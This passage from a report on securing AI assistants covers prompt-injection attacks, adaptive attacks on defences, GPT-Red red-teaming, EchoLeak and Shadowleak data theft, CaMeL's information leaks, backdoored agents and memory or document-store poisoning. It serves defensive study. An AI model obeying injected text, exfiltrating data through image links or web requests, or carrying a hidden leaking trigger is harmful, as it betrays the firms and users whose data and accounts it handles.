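| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the assistant again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

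Most of these defences originally reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign reported 2%. But the defences were mostly effective only against those attacks, not against new ones a determined attacker would write.

MELON's logic is sensible. It runs the assistant a second time without the user's request, and if the assistant makes the same tool call, the instruction must have come from the document. But the search attack often got past MELON without using any knowledge of how it worked, by finding texts that caused the harmful call only in the real run. Once the attacker knew about the second run, it could write text to make the assistant behave differently there.

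The results are probably worse than most firms would see. The program attacking each classifier received the classifier's confidence score after every try, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant wouldn't get. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than MetaSecAlign.

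Still, attackers can often get feedback themselves. Anyone can subscribe to the same office assistant, send it hundreds of emails and see which ones work before writing to the real target. Combining classifiers didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer, since they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

On a subset of the tests, the human contestants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The contestants' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it isn't a fair measure of one person's skill, but a firm with many enemies could face a similar crowd of attackers.

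### Training against an automated attacker

The three training defences in the table mostly used attacks that their developers had prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same approach failed in image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks kept adapting to the model as it trained. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training.

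OpenAI has since applied this idea on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The model, also called GPT-Red, practises against a varied group of defending models, which learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, while the defenders earn one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, which discourages them from refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as success.

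OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and keeps GPT-Red for internal use. An earlier version of GPT-Red had found an attack that imitates the target model's private reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

GPT-Red appears to be a strong attacker outside its training scenarios. On a copy of an earlier public contest, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human contestants had succeeded in 13%. *The Attacker Moves Second* had found that humans did better than automated attackers, though the two contests used different models and rules. A developer can now run far more attacks before each release than it could ever get from human testers.

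GPT-Red is the most substantial answer to *The Attacker Moves Second* so far because the attacker improves along with the defence. But a low failure rate against GPT-Red partly measures how well the model learned from GPT-Red. OpenAI says that more training kept producing new kinds of attack that worked on existing models, so there are probably others that GPT-Red hasn't found.

One way to check is to use an attacker that the model never trained against. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from such an attacker. Another test used unfamiliar attackers that could hold a conversation and change tactics after each reply. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. OpenAI notes that the fixed-test comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier models because the prompts were written to defeat them.

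Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, refusing 91.5% of requests compared with 59%. Astra's system card says its jailbreak tests left out the classifiers that protect the public service, so a real jailbreaker would face more obstacles.

### Measured rates in 2026

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra failed on 0.21% of attempts, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests in early 2026. For Anthropic's models, Digital Applied (2026) summarises the results for Claude Fable 5, and VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

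| Model | What the assistant was doing | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading outside content (attacks by GPT-Red) | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reading outside content (attacks by GPT-Red) | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, using tools or operating a computer (Gray Swan) | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, using tools or operating a computer (Gray Swan) | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
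| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

Ranking the models by the last column would be a mistake because the results depend on how each model was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate is 0.05% when the attack comes from the user, 3.77% when it comes from outside content, and 27.0% when the attacker gets 15 tries in Gray Swan's scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but failed often in a graphical interface, so a firm whose assistant clicks through web pages would learn very little from the coding result.

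The size of an improvement depends on the test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate fell 18-fold against GPT-Red but only about threefold in Gray Swan's test. A likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red. The number of attempts doesn't seem to explain it. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement.

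Gray Swan's figure also has weaknesses. Gray Swan selected the attacks, so they are probably stronger than what a typical criminal would send. But they came from contests held months before Astra's release in September, so nobody designed them to beat Astra. This is a fixed test by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, and someone who studied Astra might succeed more often than 8.5% of the time.

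The 0.41% for Fable 5 could mean very different things depending on what was counted. If it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 tries worked, Fable 5 is extremely resistant in that setting. A customer should ask the supplier which figure it reported. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

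Customers also need to know which model they are getting. In October, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-6 Sol and free users GPT-6 Luna. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and Luna 95.80%. Luna's failure rate of 4.20% is 20 times Astra's, if the tests were the same. The previous Luna's failure rate was lower, at 2.94%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A newer version therefore isn't necessarily safer, though OpenAI may have made the test harder in between.

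These models already have successors. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's new models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 11 November. If the office assistant's supplier switches to one of these newer models, the old rates may no longer apply.

Another test in Astra's system card is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and a simulated message board with posts urging it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts 52% of the time, and Astra never did. The 52% shows how badly a model with a 3.77% average can do in an unfavourable situation, but it isn't a normal failure rate, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

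### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The table applies the formula to two of the rates OpenAI measured, 0.21% and 0.05%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
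|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so even a low success rate may not protect a firm from a patient attacker. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.21% helps a lot against an attacker who tries 100 times but rather little against one who tries 1,000 times.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one of 25 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual success rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, probably because the model was easy to fool in some scenarios and very hard to fool in others.

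An average success rate hides how much an attack's chance of success varies between scenarios. Suppose an attack always works in one of a test's 100 scenarios and never works in the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, however often the attacker tries. If the attack instead has a 1% chance in every scenario, 100 independent attempts at each raise the rate to 63%. Using the average to calculate the effect of repeated attempts therefore gives too high a figure when scenarios vary. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing results for one, ten and 100 attempts, along with the rate in the worst scenario.

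The formula can also give too low a figure, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An adaptive attacker's fiftieth email should be better than the first. Once an attacker finds an email that works, it may also work against many other firms that use the same assistant. Defenders can learn from failures too. David C suggests checking the logs for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

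### Attacks on live systems

David C says that prompt injection is reported regularly, and OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks it first among the attacks to consider when building on language models. Two cases from 2026 show attacks outside a fixed test, one on an assistant with tools and the other on a public model.

The first was an authorised test on a real business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI system called Vendy. OpenAI told GPT-Red to attack Vendy. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation in which it could see the tool calls. It then used its best attacks on the real system and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses,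 and by July new safeguards were in testing.

The attack on Vendy is a warning for firms that rely on an attacker's lack of feedback, because GPT-Red needed only a close enough copy of Vendy to practise on. The harm came from actions that Vendy had permission to take as part of its job, so a filter for obviously dangerous requests would have caught little.

The second case was a series of disputes over jailbreaks of Anthropic's Fable 5. After a researcher claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, concluded that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but the distinction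 is fair, because a jailbreak can produce a forbidden-sounding answer without helping anyone do harm.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another jailbreak prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, and the next attacker will try a variation. But each attempt has to go through an account, which the provider could close after noticing dozens of blocked requests. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high risk.

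The firm with the office assistant can't close the account of a stranger who sends it email. The firm can choose a more resistant model, mark outside text and add a classifier, each of which should reduce the number of successful attacks. Some attacks will still succeed, and the damage will depend on what the assistant has permission to do.

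## Limits on what a deceived assistant can do

In one morning, an employee might ask the office assistant to summarise her unread mail, search last year's contracts and reply to a customer. Summarising mail doesn't require permission to send messages, and searching contracts doesn't require reading email from strangers. But if the assistant has every permission all day, an attacker who deceives it with one email can use them all. The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs.

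### The argument for splitting permissions

Applied to AI assistants, the argument goes as follows:

1. Some hostile text will get past the model's training and any filters.
2. That text can do serious harm only if the assistant reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can act or send something out.
3. So no single task should combine all three without a check.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta".

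The evidence for the first premise is strong, since even GPT-6 Astra still obeys a few hostile instructions and an attacker can keep trying.

The second premise holds for data theft by email, but not for every kind of harm. An attacker who wants to delete shared files doesn't need to read them. An attacker can also do harm through an assistant that can't act at all, by getting it to tell an employee that a supplier's bank details have changed. The employee then sends the payment to the attacker's account.

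A backdoored assistant can leak data without reading untrusted content, because the harmful behaviour is already in its weights. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained models to look up the user's stored details and hide them in what looked like a web search. The trigger was a few ordinary words from the user's field, such as the name of a drug. The attack required only access to private data and an outside connection.

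The conclusion also assumes that tasks stay separate. An assistant could break that separation by saving a note from an attacker's email during a task that can't send anything, then reading the note during a task that can.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a rule for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an assistant should have at most two of these properties in one session:

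- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the assistant's actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so the model no longer has the text from the old one.

The office assistant normally has all three properties. Removing any one of them would still leave the attacker something to try.

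| What the assistant gives up | How it could work in the office | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from known senders | Taking over a known sender's account |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It researches the web without logging in to anything | Feeding it false information |
| Acting freely | It writes only to approved recipients, or after the employee has read the draft | Misleading the employee into approving |

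Meta allows an assistant to change what it can access during a session. For example, it could search the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. A hostile web page it read earlier could still influence what it does there, so the switch should also block it from changing important records.

Meta took the idea partly from a rule for browser programmers. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells them to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. They can often comply by using a safer language, which doesn't make the browser less useful. Meta's rule is harder to follow because all three properties it covers are useful to the person using the assistant.

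Willison liked the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram marked an assistant as "safe" if it had untrusted inputs and could change things but had no access to private data or sensitive systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that such an assistant could change only things that didn't matter, for example inside an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is reasonable, but it means the rule works only if developers identify every system that matters.

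Evoke Security (2025) makes the more practical objection that requiring human approval shifts the burden to users, who handle it badly. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. The rule is a quick way to spot a dangerous design, but it doesn't help much with an assistant whose user needs all three properties every day.

### How CaMeL handles a request

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that lets an assistant keep all three properties but controls how information moves between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example that fits the office assistant. The employee asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

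1. A planning model reads her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the address and the document's name from the notes.
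4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record where it came from and who may see it. Anything derived from a tagged value keeps the tags.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the firm's policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to say that the assistant should forward every invoice to an outside address. The reading model may be fooled, but it can't send anything, and the program has no step that forwards invoices. The most the reading model can do is return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's earlier design, from 2023, also separated the planner from the reader, but it would have sent the document to that address. CaMeL adds tags and policies to prevent this.

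### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the assistant's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Hostile text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new branch. This holds however persuasive the text is, whereas training and classifiers only make an attack less likely to succeed.

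But the plan doesn't protect the contents of each call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. A hostile calendar entry can rewrite the message, though it can't change the recipient. The policies have to catch that kind of attack, which they can do only if someone has written a suitable one.

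Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack to estimate how much protection a fixed plan gives. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. The other 47 could succeed within a normal plan, for example by changing the details of a payment. A fixed plan should therefore stop about two-thirds of these attacks without any policies.

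In one surprising exception, a user asked the assistant to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file requested. With the policies off, an attacker could then choose the action.

Policies also offer limited protection when the user asks the assistant to act on a document that an attacker has altered. Suppose the employee asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, and an attacker has replaced the bill. The interpreter records that the account number came from the file, but it cannot check whether the bill is genuine. It must either refuse to pay any bill from a file or risk paying a false one. CaMeL's developers exclude this case from the attacks they set out to stop.

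CaMeL also trusts the user's request. If the employee pastes in text from a hostile website, the planning model treats it as part of her instructions. CaMeL can't ensure that a summary is true either, because the reading model writes it after reading the attacker's text.

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with 35 attack goals. They measure how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the assistant finishes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early completion rate of 67%. Later reruns show that results depend substantially on the setup.

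| Rerun of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo, adapted version | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Banking tasks with GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Banking tasks with GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |

The first row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design that finished 59 of the 97 tasks and blocked nearly every attack. The paper's adaptation of CaMeL may not have been the best possible. The banking results are from Garby and colleagues, who ran 16 tasks three times each. With so few tasks, the 38% could be off by more than 25 percentage points.

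By the 3/n rule, 629 failed attacks would show only that the true success rate is probably below 0.5%, and only for attacks like those in AgentDojo. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because even a more cleverly written email can't add a step to the plan.

One of the two main reasons CaMeL fails to finish tasks is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before any output exists. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect with all policies off, on a test in which one AI agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

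The other reason is that policies forbid some of what users ask for. In the banking reruns, turning the policies on cut GPT-5.2's completed runs from 32 to 18 and a second model's from 34 to 18. With similar policies, a different system's completed Slack tasks fell from 15 of 21 to eight, and its developers remark that no secure policy would allow many of these tasks. Better planning models should therefore reduce the losses from the first reason, but probably not those caused by policies.

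CaMeL also takes longer to answer because it uses two models and checks each step. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

### Gaps in CaMeL and later improvements

Garby and colleagues found flaws in how CaMeL tracks information. For example, a program might set a marker to "rich", then change it to "not rich" if the account balance is low. CaMeL tags the marker as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the marker stays public, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high.

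CaMeL can also leak information when it retries a failed run. Whether a policy blocked the run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. The software that restarts the program doesn't track this information. A four-digit PIN contains just over 13 bits, so 14 well-chosen runs could reveal it. An attacker would first have to get the planning model to write a suitable program, which is hard because that model never reads the attacker's text. Still, these leaks make CaMeL's guarantee weaker than its design suggests.

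RANDORI, an agent built by the same researchers, tests its program on invented data until it works, and only then runs it on real data. A computer-checked proof shows that its interpreter doesn't leak secrets in these ways. The planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as taking a payment amount from a file the user named. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 banking runs. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file that the user had asked the assistant to act on.

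RANDORI's results look much better than CaMeL's 18 of 48, but part of the difference may be because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several assistants work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a hostile instruction. The coordinator correctly treated the records as untrusted data, but included the summary in its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

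The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the attacks' average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to show how much the design adds to a strong model.

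Assistants that click through screens are harder to protect because the plan has to cover everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for these assistants. The plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advert as a cookie notice, and the assistant would click on it because the plan included closing cookie notices. A policy on clicking wouldn't help much, since the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

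### Simpler designs

A firm can get some of the same protection with a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. CaMeL is the most elaborate example. The table compares simpler designs with some standard security controls.

| Measure | How it works | What it doesn't stop |
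|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The model picks from preset actions and never sees the results | A wrong choice from the menu |
| Fixed plan | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | False contents in an allowed call |
| Isolated readers | A model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A false answer in the allowed format |
| Allow-list | Software permits only named recipients, sites or tools | Misuse of a permitted destination |
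| Short-lived credentials | The assistant's access expires when the task ends | An attack during the task |
| Sandbox | Tools run in an isolated environment | Misuse of whatever the sandbox can reach |
| Blocked outbound links | The app doesn't load links or images from an answer | Theft through another tool |

Isolated readers work well when a short answer is enough. Suppose the employee wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software collects the files marked yes and sends them to a fixed address. A hostile file may be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the assistant handles other files or where they go. This method doesn't work for a summary, which has to be free text.

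Short-lived credentials mainly limit what an attacker can do later with a stolen key. A key that works for a year lets the attacker keep returning to a mailbox, while one that expires after 15 minutes gives them much less time. A deceived assistant can still do a lot of damage in 15 minutes, so it helps if the key also covers only one folder or one action.

Sandboxes vary in strength. According to the security company Sophos, the agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session. Users have to turn this on, and the boundary isn't perfect, according to OpenClaw's documentation. A tool called nono blocks access to sensitive files and keeps passwords out of the agent's memory. But if a sandboxed assistant has permission to send email, an attacker can still use it to send data out.

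Ordinary software should enforce these controls, because a model that an attacker has deceived can't be relied on to restrict itself. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that access controls must still work when an agent is mistaken. This also makes them useful against backdoors. Zhang and Pei note that a strict allow-list of outside connections reduces the risk from their attack, and the run-time monitor in *SilentCall* could check the calls that are still allowed.

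### Human confirmation

Most of these designs ask the user when software can't decide. This helps only if the user notices the harmful request. If the assistant falls for an email with probability p, and the employee approves the resulting action with probability q, the attacker succeeds with probability p × q. At p = 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has these chances of at least one success, if attempts are independent:

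| Share of harmful requests the employee approves | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% |

Employees probably approve a larger share of requests when the requests are more frequent. If the assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, an employee sees about 10,000 requests in a working year. If only one of them is hostile, she would be right 9,999 times by clicking "yes" every time, so she has little reason to keep reading them carefully.

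The evidence for approval fatigue is mostly indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, but don't estimate how often this happens. Willison points to the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. His case shows that an expert can make this kind of mistake, but not how often office workers do.

Software meant to involve the user can fail too. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a "watch mode" meant to pause the assistant on sensitive sites when the user looked away. In October 2025, Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and the assistant kept going after he switched to another application.

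A firm could measure its own approval rate by planting harmless test requests, as many firms already do with fake phishing emails. If employees rejected all 60 test requests, the 3/n rule would put the true approval rate below about 5%. That bound would apply only to requests like the planted ones, and employees who expect a test may be unusually careful.

Asking the user for approval less often should also help. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the assistant read low-risk data without approval, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data affects a change to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments or outgoing email. They don't test this on real users. The approval request should also show the actual recipient and attachments, taken directly from the tool call, because a deceived model might describe a harmful action as routine.

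### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a firm's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

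An attacker sent an email that looked like an ordinary business request. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the attacker's instructions in the email and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image without a click, which sent the details to the attacker.

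Several defences failed. A classifier missed the hostile email, and a filter for outside links missed the link in the answer. The app loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites could pass requests on to other sites.

The missing limit was on what could leave the firm while Copilot was handling both a stranger's email and internal files. Displaying an answer could send data out, so Copilot had all three properties in the Rule of Two. A developer might have missed this because Copilot couldn't send email in this setting. Human confirmation would have helped only if the app had asked before loading the image.

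A fixed plan alone wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak. The plan for answering a question ends with showing the answer, and the hostile email could influence the answer's content. To stop the attack, CaMeL would also have needed a policy that treated loading an image as sending data.

The most direct fix is to stop the app from loading outside images in answers. Reddy and Gujral also suggest leaving external email out of answers about internal matters unless the user asks for it. This would have kept the hostile email away from the confidential files, but an employee asking about a project could then miss a real message from a new client.

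An assistant can still leak data when the app blocks images if it can reach the web in other ways. In a related attack called Shadowleak, researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it was connected to Gmail. They hid an instruction in an email to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a firm monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected it. A firm that relies on blocked links therefore has to find out whether its supplier also limits the connections the assistant makes from the supplier's servers.

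## Memory, document stores and add-ons

An assistant keeps collecting material after its release. It saves notes about its user, and the firm gives it documents to search. People also install connectors, which link it to services such as a calendar, and skills, which are folders of written instructions that often include scripts. The serving software puts whatever seems relevant into the model's input, so any of this material can change what the assistant does. If an attacker wrote part of it, the assistant has lost its integrity, even though its weights still match the supplier's hash.

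### How a false fact reaches a later task

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. Applied to the office assistant, it goes like this:

1. The employee asks the assistant to read a web page about travel disruption. A paragraph that is invisible to her names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider.
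2. The software extracts all the text on the page, hidden or not, and the assistant saves the claim as a fact about the firm's travel arrangements.
3. A month passes, and the employee uses the assistant for other work.
4. Her flight is cancelled and she asks what to do. The software searches the assistant's memory for notes about travel and adds the false one to the model's input.
5. The assistant tells her to contact ABC Travel Support.

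The search in step 4 usually compares meanings. Software turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the notes closest to the request. An attacker can therefore make the search more likely to pick the false fact by wording it like the questions the employee is likely to ask.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for text to enter memory. The assistant can follow an instruction in a document to remember something. It can also follow an instruction in its system prompt to save anything useful, as probably happened in step 2. When a conversation gets too long, the software may save a summary that includes the attacker's claim. Some assistants also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step an attacker added.

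In a test of two agents running the same language model, attacks got into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and Hermes's 67% of the time. Once there, they influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory into every session, which makes it better at remembering its user but also easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

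### Measured success rates

Early experiments were set up in ways that helped the attacker a lot. The MINJA attack, presented in 2025, planted memories through ordinary user queries. It planted them successfully over 95% of the time and changed later behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the conditions were largely idealised. Another attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so it wouldn't work on a system that removes duplicates, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026).

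In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to read. The table shows results for false memories meant to change the assistant's actions, such as where it uploads files. To measure the last two columns fairly, the researchers planted the false memories themselves.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it for a related request | Acted on it once retrieved |
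|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude's advantage came almost entirely from refusing to save the false memory. The full attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the later request was related to the false memory, and 0% to 5% of the time when it wasn't. The attack also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude in 24 of 25 tries each, but the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. All six models are now at least several months old.

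A planted memory can take effect many sessions later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) had an email assistant read one hostile email and then complete 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the assistant then emailed the user's details to the attacker in 80% to 100% of tests, depending on the type of memory. With GPT-5-mini, it did so in 15% to 85%. The researchers had refined each email against a copy of the system, which a real attacker could also build.

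Genuine notes make the attack weaker because they compete with the false one for retrieval. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems using GPT-5.6 Luna. When the memory started empty and every task came from one field, their strongest attacks changed 9% to 46% of later tasks. When the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from four fields, the range fell to 0% to 5%. But an attacker who wants to redirect a payment needs to affect only one task, and with one of the systems the attack still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

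Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found higher rates in *MemSecBench*. Across 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. In some cases the attacker typed the false rule directly into a session with the assistant, so a stranger who can only send email would probably succeed less often.

### Poisoned document stores

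Many assistants answer questions by searching a store of documents and giving the model the closest matches, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker who planted only five malicious texts for each target question in a store of millions could make the model give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

A large store gives little protection because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. If the software retrieves five passages, an attacker who writes five that closely match the question can take up all five places. But the attacker has to guess the question, and has to write new passages for each new question.

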